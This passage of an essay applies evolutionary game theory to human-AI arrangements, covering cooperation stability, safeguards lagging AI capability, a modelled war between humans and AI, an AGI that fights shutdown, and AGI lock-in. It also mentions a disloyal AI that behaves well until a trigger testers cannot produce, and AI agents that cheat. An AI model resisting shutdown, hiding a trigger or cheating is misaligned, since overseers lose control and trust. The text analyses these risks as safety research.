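Other changes to the payoffs can also reverse the effect. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, model two species that share the cost of producing a benefit, with one evolving eight times as fast as the other. The faster species gets more at first, but a large enough extra reward for joint effort shifts the advantage to the slower one. A host can also come out ahead when it alone deals with many fast-evolving partners, a case more like a person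 directing a team of AI agents. When many hosts deal with many partners, which is more like an open market, the faster side comes out ahead.

Information can also be a source of bargaining power. In another 1993 paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, Young modeled members of two populations dividing a fixed sum. Each player looks at a sample of the other side's past demands and, apart from occasional mistakes, makes the demand that would do best against that sample. If the two demands exceed the sum, both players get nothing. A few unusually high demands can look like a trend in a small sample but hardly affect a large one, so a poorly informed player gives way more easily.

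If both sides value money in proportion to the amount, the long-run division is roughly proportional to the sample sizes. AIs that consulted 30 past deals while humans consulted 10 would get about three quarters of the sum. AI systems would probably be faster and better informed than humans. When *v* is greater than 1, these two differences have opposite effects, and no single model discussed here shows which effect is larger.

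### AI agents that never change

Some AI agents may never adapt because their developers have fixed their behavior. Suppose AI agents that always cooperate replace 21 of the 100 best responders in a mixed Cooperate–Guard population. Moving the other 79 players from guarding to cooperation then takes 39 mistakes instead of 60, while moving them from cooperation to guarding still takes 40. All-Cooperate becomes the stochastically stable state, even though those 79 players are as free to guard as before. A fixed Cooperator has less influence on the ring. It stops Guards from spreading past it, but it can't convert the Guards next to it, because a player with one guarding neighbor prefers to guard.

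*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of influence in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver either half of a sum or a tenth of it, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who imitate successful players in their own role, including AIs. Without AI agents, the population mostly settles on low offers that receivers accept.

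AI receivers that refuse low offers did more for fairness than AI proposers that always made fair ones. Under weak selection, one strict AI receiver was enough to make nearly all human proposers offer half and nearly all human receivers insist on it. This is partly because its strategy can never die out, so humans can always copy it again. A proposer that always makes fair offers gives receivers no reason to be strict, because lenient receivers get the same offer.

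Song and colleagues report that under very strong selection it takes about 58 strict receivers, or only about 8 proposers that predict what each receiver will accept and offer half only to strict ones. These thresholds are probably artifacts of computer arithmetic. With 57 or fewer strict receivers, a sum in the formula for the fixation probability is too large for standard double-precision numbers. When computed with logarithms instead, the paper's formulas give thresholds of about 76 strict receivers and 13 discriminating proposers. Fewer proposers than receivers are still needed, but the reported thresholds would be a poor guide to how many agents to deploy.

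Experiments with people give some support to the general idea. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small fraction of bots that behaved partly at random improved human coordination on networks, and that players who always cooperated stabilized cooperation among more selfish people. But these agents stay fixed only until their owner changes them. If the 21 fixed Cooperators all ran on one model, an update that turned them into Guards would take the population more than halfway to the point where all-Cooperate breaks down.

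### Which structures resemble AI systems

The ring is useful mainly because it makes contagion easy to follow. Software agents are not arranged in a line and can easily contact almost anyone. An open market in which agents deal with strangers seems closer to a mixed population. Small teams with fixed members are closer to a sparse network, as are Vaid's networks. When each agent has six neighbors, the σ rule already favors Guard.

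Even in small teams, the σ rule applies only if agents copy the partners they deal with. Nowak and colleagues note that players may interact in one network and copy in another. A developer who adopts whichever design scores best across the whole market is copying from everyone. Cooperators then don't tend to end up next to each other, so they lose the advantage that σ measures.

A star more plausibly describes some AI systems, such as those in which one coordinating agent directs many others that have no contact with each other. Its σ is 1, so it offers Cooperate no protection under weak selection. The outcome also depends on the central player, which the model treats as just another imitator, whereas a real coordinating agent might follow instructions that no one in the network can influence.

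Most of these models keep each player's partners fixed, but AI agents may be able to choose theirs. Weidenholzer surveys models in which players can move between locations. A Cooperator who meets Guards can leave instead of switching strategies, so Guards end up alone and the strategy with the higher payoff for everyone wins. If some players cannot move, both conventions can coexist. In models where players instead form links, the risk-dominant outcome can return if links take little effort to form, because everyone then connects with everyone, as in a mixed population. Easy communication among AI agents could thus work against cooperation unless they can also refuse partners.

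Existing models also typically treat AI agents as independent, although many may belong to one company or act for one interest group. Han and colleagues therefore suggest models with several levels, in which agents interact with agents and organizations with organizations.

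## When the payoffs themselves change

The last few sections varied mistake rates, networks and speeds of adaptation, but a Guard nearly always received 3. AI progress could change that number. The payoff from guarding would rise if protection took fewer resources, or if AI agents learned to do alone what they now need partners for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns about relying on stability within a fixed game, but the warning applies here only by analogy, because the paper specifies no payoffs or population dynamics. The Cooperate–Guard game specifies both, so it can show how much a fixed-game test misses.

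### Raising the payoff from guarding

Let *g* be the payoff from guarding. Cooperating does better than guarding when 5*p* > *g*, so the share of Cooperators, *p*, has to exceed *g*/5. The table applies this threshold to 100 players who choose best replies. The last column gives the rate at which a small minority of Guards shrinks under replicator dynamics.

| *g* | Guards that all-Cooperate can absorb | Mistakes to leave all-Cooperate | Mistakes to leave all-Guard | Recovery rate of all-Cooperate |
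|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 60% | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| 3 | up to 40% | 40 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | up to 20% | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| 4.9 | up to 2% | 2 | 98 | 0.1 |

Cooperate is risk-dominant while *g* is below 2.5, and Guard is risk-dominant above that. But all-Cooperate remains a strict equilibrium, and therefore an ESS, until *g* reaches 5. Above 5, a lone Guard earns more than the Cooperators around it, so all-Cooperate is no longer an equilibrium.

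Checking only for an ESS would give the same answer every time as *g* rose from 2 to 4.9, even though all-Cooperate becomes far more vulnerable to accidental errors. When *g* is 4, at least 20 players must err at once to upset all-Cooperate. If each player errs independently 1 percent of the time, the chance of that is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰. When *g* is 4.9, two simultaneous errors are enough, and the chance of two or more is 26 percent.

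### Structural stability

The tests in earlier sections disturb the population but keep the game fixed. Structural stability, which Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced in 1937, concerns changes to the model itself. A model is structurally stable if every small enough change in its equations preserves its qualitative behavior. The equilibria may move slightly, but their number stays the same, and each remains stable or unstable as before.

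Structural stability is separate from the stability of any particular state. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, the population circles around equal thirds forever. If a win were worth 1.01 instead of 1, the population would spiral in toward equal thirds, and if it were worth 0.99, the population would spiral away. The equal mixture is Lyapunov stable, but the model is not structurally stable. In two-population Hawk–Dove, the even mixture is unstable, but the model is structurally stable. The populations leave the even mixture after almost any disturbance, and they would still do so if the prize were slightly larger or smaller.

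*Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) applies a similar idea to single equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-robust if every game with slightly different payoffs has an equilibrium close by. When *g* is 3, all-Cooperate and all-Guard are payoff-robust. So is the mixture with 60 percent Cooperators, even though it is unstable, since it only moves to 62 percent if *g* rises to 3.1. When *g* is exactly 5, all-Cooperate is an equilibrium but is not payoff-robust, because the slightest increase in *g* eliminates it.

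Like the ESS, both definitions require resistance only to small enough changes. At 4.9 the Cooperate–Guard game is structurally stable, although an increase of little more than 0.1 would end cooperation. A more informative measure is how far the payoffs are from the nearest bifurcation, a point at which the qualitative behavior changes.

### How a bifurcation ends cooperation

As *g* rises toward 5, the unstable mixture at *g*/5 moves toward all-Cooperate. The two meet when *g* is 5, and all-Cooperate becomes unstable. This is a transcritical bifurcation, in which two equilibria meet and exchange stability. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) analyzes such bifurcations in a model where cooperators restore a shared environment and the temptation to defect varies.

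Steady mutation from Cooperate to Guard makes the bifurcation happen at a lower *g*. Suppose the mutation rate *u* is 0.05. When *g* is 3, the stable mixture has 97 percent Cooperators. When *g* reaches 4, it still has 90 percent, but it merges with the unstable mixture. If *g* rises any further, both mixtures disappear and the population moves to all-Guard. In general, cooperation ends when (5 − *g*)² falls below 20*u*.

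An observer who tracked only the share of Cooperators would see it fall by seven percentage points and then collapse. Lowering *g* back to 3 would not restore cooperation, because all-Guard is stable whenever the payoff from guarding is above 0. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes robustness (staying within acceptable conditions under specified changes) from resilience, which includes the ability to restore essential functions after a disruption. In this example, cooperation is robust until *g* reaches 4, but it is not resilient once the population has settled on all-Guard. Gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over human roles, might also be hard to reverse even if its causes disappeared.

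Slow recovery may be a better warning sign than a fall in cooperation. Without mutation, a few Guards take 20 times as long to disappear when *g* is 4.9 as when it is 3. Climate scientists have tried to predict sudden shifts from a similar change in the pattern of fluctuations, but *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) notes that others have questioned how reliable this is. Random disturbances can carry a system out of its basin without any bifurcation, and then there may be no warning.

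When payoffs fluctuate, their average can mislead about which type will spread. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (Stollmeier, 2018) shows that a prisoner's dilemma with fluctuating payoffs may behave like Hawk–Dove with constant ones. In Cooperate–Guard, suppose that each type's numbers multiply by its payoff every period, and that a few Guards among Cooperators get 2 and 9 in alternate periods. The Guards become rarer, even though their average payoff of 5.5 is higher than the Cooperators' 5. The ratio of Guards to Cooperators falls to 40 percent of its previous value in a bad period and rises by 80 percent in a good one, so after both it is 72 percent of what it was.

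### Change that is too fast

Ashwin and colleagues describe three ways a system can tip from one state to another. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out of a basin, as when 40 Cooperators err at once. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the stable state disappears or loses its stability. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state still exists but moves too quickly for the system to follow.

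With a change of variables, their simplest example can describe safeguards that try to keep up with AI. Let *z* be the gap between what AI systems can do and what the safeguards cover, and let *r* be the speed at which AI capability grows. Then

d*z*/d*t* = *r* − *z*(2 − *z*).

The last term is how fast the safeguards catch up. A small gap prompts repairs, which speed up as the gap grows to 1. Beyond 1, the people responsible understand the systems less well and repairs slow down. If the gap exceeds 2, it widens even when capability has stopped growing.

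At every level of capability, there is a stable state in which the safeguards have caught up completely. Whether they stay close to it depends on *r*. Suppose capability rises by 10 in total. At a speed of 0.5, the gap never exceeds 0.3 and closes when the growth ends. At a speed of 2, the gap passes 2 after about 1.6 units of time, when capability has risen by only about 3. Halting AI progress at that point would be too late for the safeguards to catch up. They can catch up at a speed of at most 1, so they fall behind if faster growth continues long enough.

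Recovery from small disturbances gives a poor estimate of this limit. Ashwin and colleagues begin with a linear approximation, in which a system's lag behind its moving equilibrium equals the equilibrium's speed divided by the recovery rate. The system tips when the lag exceeds the distance to the edge of the basin. Here the safeguards recover from small gaps at a rate of 2, and the edge is 2 away from equilibrium, so the approximation suggests that any speed below 4 is safe. The true limit is 1, because the recovery rate falls as the gap grows. People who see their institutions repair small problems could therefore overestimate how much speed those institutions can handle.

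This example is not a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure such a gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar capability–control gap and notes that neither capability nor control has an agreed scale. It adds that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, while a constant one may already be unsafe. Some arrangements also cannot tip in this way. In Cooperate–Guard without mutation, all-Cooperate stays in the same place as *g* rises, so the population cannot lag behind it.

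### When players change their own payoffs

In the examples so far, payoffs change for outside reasons, but players can also change them. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) simulated populations of 100 players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gained *B* (initially 3) when the other cooperated and lost *C* (initially 1) when it cooperated itself. A strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

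Cooperation quickly became common when only strategies could mutate. Stewart and Plotkin then let payoffs mutate as well, with each extra unit of cost bringing 1.25 extra units of benefit. Costs and benefits both rose, and defectors took over.

The collapse begins with changes that make cooperation more rewarding. Cooperators who meet each other earn *B* − *C*, so selection among them favors higher stakes. By the time *C* has risen to 5, *B* is 8, and mutual cooperation pays 3 instead of 2. But the benefit is now only 1.6 times the cost, down from 3 times, and that ratio determines which cooperative strategies can resist defectors. For example, one strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, half the time after mutual defection, and 20 percent of the time after being exploited. By Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, it resists invasion at the original stakes but not at the higher ones.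 Average payoffs often fell during the simulations, although mutual cooperation would have paid more than before.

The result also held when selection was weak and when payoffs mutated less often than strategies, but it depends on how benefits and costs trade off. If the benefit *B* rises while the cost *C* stays the same, cooperation remains stable. If costs rise faster than benefits, populations can even become more cooperative. In another version of the model, players could evolve to recover some of what they lost to defectors. Cooperation still collapsed, but the game then became a form of Hawk–Dove in which players mostly took turns cooperating.

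Giving AI agents wider access to a company's systems could involve the same trade-off. It increases what both sides gain from honest work, but also what one side loses if the other defects. Stewart and Plotkin's results suggest looking at the ratio between these gains and losses, because the gains from cooperation can keep rising until cooperation collapses.

Payoffs can also respond directly to how many players cooperate, and this sometimes makes a mixture more stable. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) reports stable mixtures that would be unstable if the payoffs stayed fixed at the same values. Suppose that guarding pays 6*p* − 0.6, perhaps because a more cooperative population has more wealth to protect. When 60 percent cooperate, guarding pays 3, as in the original game, and both strategies do equally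 well. In the original game, any shift away from this mixture would grow. Now, if cooperation falls to 50 percent, cooperating pays 2.5 and guarding only 2.4, so cooperation recovers. If it rises to 70 percent, guarding pays slightly more and cooperation falls back.

Quetti and colleagues also found that delays can destabilize these mixtures and cause lasting oscillations. In this example, the mixture becomes unstable if the payoff from guarding depends on what the share of Cooperators was more than about 0.74 time units earlier. A regulator who adjusted the payoffs to keep humans and AI in balance would therefore need reasonably current information.

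Expectations can have a similar effect. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), a human authority either trusts an AGI or tries to shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. The game has a peaceful equilibrium and one in which both sides attack. The paper holds the AGI's incentive to fight fixed but notes that it could rise if the AGI expected an imminent attack. A false alarm might then end a peace that would have lasted under fixed payoffs.

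### Shifts of power that no peaceful division survives

War destroys resources that the two sides could have divided, so there is always some division both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why rational states might fight anyway. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a state that is gaining power cannot commit to not using that power later. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that the same problem could arise between humans and AI systems with conflicting goals, since AI may gain power quickly through larger training runs, sudden new abilities or self-improvement.

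Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for such a war. Two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. A war destroys a fraction *d* of all present and future benefits, and the winner keeps the rest. The rising side would win with probability *p* now and *p* + Δ from the next period onward. If both sides are patient enough, the declining side prefers war to anything the rising side can credibly offer when

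Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose a war between humans and AI would destroy a fifth of everything, and AI's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 70 percent. Then Δ(1 − *d*) is 0.32, which is greater than *d*, 0.2. The table shows what each side could expect from war per period, and which shares for humans both sides would prefer to war.

| | AI's chance of winning | Humans' payoff from war | AI's payoff from war | Peaceful share for humans |
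|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 30% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| After the shift | 70% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

Many divisions are peaceful before the shift in power and many are peaceful after it, but no division is peaceful in both situations. Powell's condition holds exactly when the two ranges do not overlap. A test that held the balance of power fixed would find peaceful divisions in each situation.

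Humans could ask for more now to make up for getting less later, but the most they can get now is all of the current period's benefits. If both sides value each period's benefits at 95 percent of the previous period's, fighting now is worth 0.56/0.05 = 11.2 to humans. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 0.44/0.05 = 9.36 to them, so they attack, even though war leaves the two sides a combined 16 and peace would have left them 20.

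A slower shift could preserve peace. If AI's chance of winning rose evenly over five periods, humans could take everything during those periods, and AI would accept because it expected to gain later. Peace would then be worth up to 11.33 to humans, slightly more than war. If humans were more patient, the shift would have to be slower to keep the peace. If benefits lost only 1 percent of their value per period, the same rise would have to take about 24 periods.

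Neither side in this example has hidden information or misjudges the other. As Fearon points out, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. AI could cause this problem without wanting war or hating humans, as long as humans expected it to use its stronger bargaining position.

Whether a shift in power causes a war depends heavily on the damage the war would do. In Fearon's model, war does a fixed amount of damage once, which matters little to a side that cares about the distant future. If both sides are patient enough, almost any increase in one side's power will therefore cause a war. In Powell's model, the damage lasts forever, so only a large shift causes a war. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points.

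Some agreements would themselves shift power, such as those on whether AI may improve itself or whether humans may keep an off-switch, which are Goldstein's examples. According to Powell, concessions that shift power need not lead to war if each one changes the balance only slightly, but a large enough shift can. This supports Goldstein's proposal to cap increases in AI capability, if humans can enforce the cap.

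The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object that if everyone could see a military buildup from the start, the stronger side could threaten to strike before its rival finished, and the rival would not begin (summarized in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance). Similarly, humans who could see a transition to independent AI coming might be able to halt it. But Goldstein thinks AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure, and a threat deters little if AI can grow stronger unnoticed.

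The rising side might instead try to make its restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage from AI. According to the paper, this is likely to be difficult if rivals are very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them, but more promising if they are unsure. Doubt can also help in the human–AI example. Suppose that AI might not gain power, or might not use it, and that humans would then keep a share of 0.76. If humans will learn next period whether AI will gain power and use it, they attack now only if they think the chance that it will is above about 70 percent.

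## How long an arrangement lasts, and whether it can last forever

Stochastic stability ranks arrangements by their share of the very long run, but it doesn't measure how long that run has to be. In the 100-player Cooperate–Guard game, all-Guard is stochastically stable, yet best responders who err 1 percent of the time and start in all-Cooperate should stay there for more than 10⁵⁰ periods. A period is the time in which each player revises once on average. Even at a billion revisions per player per second, that would be more than 10³³ years, while the universe is about 14 billion years old. From that start, a prediction of all-Guard based on stochastic stability would be wrong for as long as anyone could check.

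### Exit times

The exit time of an arrangement is the average wait before a disturbance ends it. An arrangement is metastable if it will end eventually but its exit time is much longer than the period that matters. All-Cooperate is metastable here, although it is not stochastically stable. This is why, as Ellison pointed out in the article on local interaction, a description of play over a finite horizon has to account for how fast the population converges.

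Counting mutations, or mistakes, shows roughly how long a population takes to leave a convention, as well as which convention wins in the long run. In the 2000 article that introduced the radius and coradius, Ellison relates a convention's long-run stability to how quickly populations move toward it and away from it. With a mistake rate of 1 percent, a population in the earlier example of three message formats takes on the order of 10¹⁰ periods to leave Red, 10⁶ to leave Green and 10⁴ to leave Blue. A population that starts with Blue reaches Red after roughly a million periods, because it can stop at Green on the way. If all five mistakes needed to get from Blue to Red had to happen at once, the wait would be about 10,000 times longer.

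Exit times are very sensitive to how mistakes happen. Suppose that Cooperate–Guard players follow the logit rule, which makes mistakes rarer the more payoff they lose, and that the mistake rate in all-Cooperate is again 1 percent. All-Cooperate then lasts only about 10¹³ periods instead of more than 10⁵⁰, because guarding by mistake loses less payoff as the population approaches the tipping point, and so happens more often.

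With slightly more noise, all-Cooperate is not even metastable. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) shows that under the logit rule, the wait for the risk-dominant strategy to take over grows exponentially with population size when noise is below a critical level. Above that level, the wait has an upper limit that holds for any population size. Applied to the Cooperate–Guard game, their method gives a critical mistake rate of about 6 percent in all-Cooperate. At 10 percent, half of a large population is guarding after about seven revisions per player. If all mistakes were equally likely, the critical rate would be 40 percent.

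### When one outcome is irreversible

The stationary distributions in earlier sections assume that a population can get from any state to any other. This fails if there is an absorbing state, one that the population can enter but never leave, such as human extinction. Suppose extinction has a one-in-a-billion chance in each period, whether players cooperate or guard. The population is certain to go extinct eventually, so the stationary distribution gives all-Cooperate and all-Guard a share of zero. The same is true if the chance is one in ten. The standard test therefore can't distinguish a very safe arrangement from a very dangerous one.

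Human extinction might not end civilization permanently, so whether it counts as absorbing depends on whether humanity or civilization is supposed to last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilization.

One way around the problem is to compare exit times directly. Another is to look at how populations behave before they reach the absorbing state. A quasi-stationary distribution is a set of shares that stays the same from one period to the next among populations that have not yet reached that state. For example, suppose a population moves between arrangements with these probabilities each period.

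| From | To all-Cooperate | To all-Guard | To extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Cooperate | 97.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| All-Guard | 1% | 94% | 5% |

If extinction were impossible and the chances of switching stayed the same, the population would spend two thirds of its time in all-Guard. But all-Guard leads to extinction ten times as often as all-Cooperate does, so two thirds of the populations that survive for a long time are in all-Cooperate.

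With these shares, 2 percent of the surviving populations go extinct in each period. Méléard and Villemonais (2011) prove in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* that the extinction rate is constant for a population that starts from a quasi-stationary distribution. If λ is the chance of surviving one period, the expected time to extinction is 1/(1 − λ). Here λ is 0.98, so the expected time is 50 periods. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (2017) applies the same formula to games in which the number of players can fall to zero.

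The risk can also fall without any arrangement becoming safer. If many populations start in all-Guard, 5 percent of them go extinct in the first period, but the rate among the survivors falls toward 2 percent as a growing share of them are cooperating. Méléard and Villemonais connect this pattern to the finding that human death rates level off at advanced ages. If old institutions collapse less often than young ones, part of the reason may be that the fragile ones have already collapsed.

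Quasi-stationary shares are useful only if populations settle into them before they are likely to go extinct. In the example, settling takes about 20 periods, which is not much shorter than the expected survival time of 50. The gap between these times is much clearer in large systems. *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems* (Faure and Schreiber, 2011) studies a broad class of models that includes evolutionary games. If a model without noise has an attractor away from extinction, then under the paper's conditions the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of individuals. Before extinction, the population spends nearly all its time near such attractors. However, the result requires random disturbances to shrink as the system grows, as they do when they come from independent accidents that average out. A war or a shared software fault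 may be just as damaging in a population of a billion as in one of a hundred.

Metastability also helps reconcile the two conflicting forecasts for Hawk–Dove. Without mutation, the states in which everyone plays the same strategy are absorbing, and chance eventually eliminates either Hawks or Doves. But *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) shows that when a mixture is attracting, a large population first settles near it and stays there for a long time. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) reports that researchers have used this idea to reconcile the two kinds of analysis. A mixture of conflict and restraint could therefore be a good forecast for any period people care about, even if its long-run share is zero.

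### The condition for lasting forever

Some people hope that a good arrangement will last forever. To see what that requires, let the hazard *h*ₜ be the probability that an arrangement ends in period *t*, if it has lasted until then. Its chance of surviving *T* periods is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)⋯(1 − *h*ₜ), with *t* = *T* in the last factor.

If every hazard is below 1, the arrangement has a positive chance of lasting forever exactly when the hazards sum to a finite number. For any hazard *h*, 1 − *h* is at most e⁻ʰ, so the chance of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, which falls to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards must eventually stay below one half. From then on 1 − *h* is at least e⁻²ʰ, so the chance of survival can't fall to zero.

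The table compares three arrangements that each have a 1 percent hazard in the first period.

| Hazard | Survives 100 periods | Survives a million | Survives a trillion | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.01, halving each period | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.01/*t* | 95% | 87% | 75% | 0 |

An arrangement with a constant hazard, however small, will eventually end. If the hazard instead halves every period, the hazards add up to only 0.02 and most of the danger passes within a few periods, so the arrangement can last forever. In the last arrangement, the hazard falls toward zero in proportion to 1/*t*. The sum of 1/*t* grows without limit, so this arrangement is certain to end, although it has an even chance of surviving about 10³⁰ periods. Its average exit time is infinite even though it cannot last forever, because the small chance of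 extremely long survival dominates the average.

No realistic amount of observation could show that an arrangement will last forever. Suppose one arrangement has a hazard, or chance of ending in period *t*, of 0.01/*t*, and another has a hazard of 0.01/*t*¹·¹. The first has an 87 percent chance of surviving a million periods and the second has a 92 percent chance, but the first has zero chance of lasting forever and the second has a 90 percent chance. Or suppose an arrangement has a constant but unknown hazard, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the outset. After it has survived *t* periods, the chance that it ends in the next one is 1/(*t* + 2). These chances sum to infinity, so however long it has survived, its chance of lasting forever is still zero. A claim of permanence therefore has to explain why the hazard keeps falling fast enough for its sum over all periods to be finite.

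In the original Cooperate–Guard model, population growth could allow all-Cooperate to last forever. Every two additional players make it last about ten times as long. If the population gained three members each time its age increased tenfold, the hazards would have a finite sum, and all-Cooperate would almost certainly never end. This works only because the players err independently.

### The lock-in claim

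The best-known argument that a social order could last for an astronomically long time involves a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency might be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, traces the idea of AI lock-in to Bostrom in 2005. A singleton has no rival on Earth that could conquer it, but that doesn't guarantee it will last, because a world government can still split or change its policies.

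Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove most of the other hazards too. It claims that people with AGI could build institutions that would pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goal might be to enforce a ban on certain weapons, keep decisions democratic, or always do what some group of humans would have wanted. The paper does not predict that people will build such institutions.

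The argument begins with storing a complete copy of an AGI that had discussed a goal at length with its founders. The AGI could then be consulted about new cases that laws don't address. Error correction would keep the copy intact. Suppose a computer stores each bit five times and regularly resets all five copies to the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between resets, the majority will be wrong only about once in 10¹⁷ resets. Similar methods can protect computation, and the total work for *w* operations grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*.

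The institution would then need AI systems that stay loyal to the stored goal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a well-tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and using majority votes to cancel random drift. For difficult decisions, the institution could restart several copies of the original AGI and give them the evidence in different orders, to check whether the order affected their judgment.

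Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested economic and military power. It could then run loyal AI systems that far outnumbered both humans and disloyal AIs, and it could watch everyone if necessary. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues report that computing has historically become at least six times cheaper per decade, which would reduce the yearly cost to about $2,400 after 20 years. They also think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

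They name three things that could still end such an institution: a powerful alien civilization, the exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. They consider aliens the most likely of these but expect no contact for billions of years. They are more confident about storage and defense than about loyalty, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

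### Whether low copying error is enough

An institution's total hazard is roughly the sum of the hazards from each separate cause, so the largest ones determine how long it lasts. Suppose that, per century, the chance of corrupted storage is 10⁻¹², the chances of a successful attack and of internal conflict are each 10⁻⁵, and the chance of a harmful reinterpretation of the goal is 10⁻⁴. The institution should last about 830,000 years, and perfect storage would add almost nothing. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a similar case from politics, in which eliminating aging would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg.

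An institution has an even chance of lasting a trillion years only if its hazard from all causes averages at most about 7 in 100 billion per century. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that hazard stayed the same, civilization would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years and almost no chance of surviving a billion. They argue that an AI civilization would be much hardier because it would be immune to biological pandemics and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked the sun.

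Redundancy protects against independent failures, but not against an event that destroys every copy. Suppose an institution keeps its records at six sites, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces lost sites by the next year. The chance of losing all six at once is 10⁻¹² per year, or about 0.1 percent over a billion years. If the institution added another site whenever its age increased tenfold, the yearly chances of losing every site would have a small, finite sum, and the records would almost certainly last forever. But if an event that destroyed every site happened once in a million years on average, the records would last only about a million years on average, no matter how many sites there were.

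Finnveden and colleagues recognize that error correction assumes errors are independent, and they treat worldwide disasters and deliberate attacks separately. They are unsure how much control an institution would need, mainly because a hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralized enough. Identical copies of an AI would make this worse because they would share any flaw. A disloyal AI might also behave well until it received a signal that testers could not produce, such as the factors of a very large number. The proposed defenses are to supervise any system that receives an unprecedented input and to inspect its internal computations. The inspections would have to succeed against such strategies for millions of years, and reliable storage does not make that more likely.

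Internal conflict would be unlikely as long as all the AI systems shared the same goal. Brain emulations might not share a goal, since each copy of a person could care mainly about its own happiness. Systems that had learned different things might also interpret the same goal differently. A central authority could settle such disputes, but it would be a single point of failure. Several authorities would have to agree with one another. Majority voting protects against a copy that drifts at random, but not against an argument or a bad example that sways most copies in the same way, as an accepted cheat did in Vaid's experiments. Those experiments give some support to resets, because the cheating largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over.

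Reinterpretation seems to be the hardest hazard to bound. An instruction to protect democracy, even if perfectly preserved, does not settle whether a million copies of one AI should have a million votes. To answer, the original AGI would have to learn about a world its founders never imagined, which could change how it understands the goal. Finnveden and colleagues grant that it can be unclear whether such a change is drift or a reasonable response to new information. They suggest that a cautious institution could avoid troubling arguments and, if necessary, halt progress in philosophy or even technology. But a filter for dangerous arguments would have to recognize them without being misled by them, and it might have the same weaknesses as the systems it protected.

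Stopping progress would also increase other hazards. Earth will probably become uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, and an institution that froze its technology too early could not leave before then. It would also be weaker if it ever met aliens. The argument is therefore much stronger for millions of years than for trillions, and Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about a million-year civilization on Earth because it could survive complete stagnation.

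Even a successful lock-in might not preserve an arrangement between humans and AI. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large reduction in uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out, so human extinction counts. An institution that did what its founders would have wanted could also continue after every human had died. To preserve human control, it would have to keep humans alive, keep listening to them, and prevent anyone from manipulating what they asked for. A locked-in institution could still allow change from a few sources it endorsed, such as democratic votes, while resisting all others.

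### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could last a million years without being that secure from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable, because AGI could arrive before such a regime lost power.

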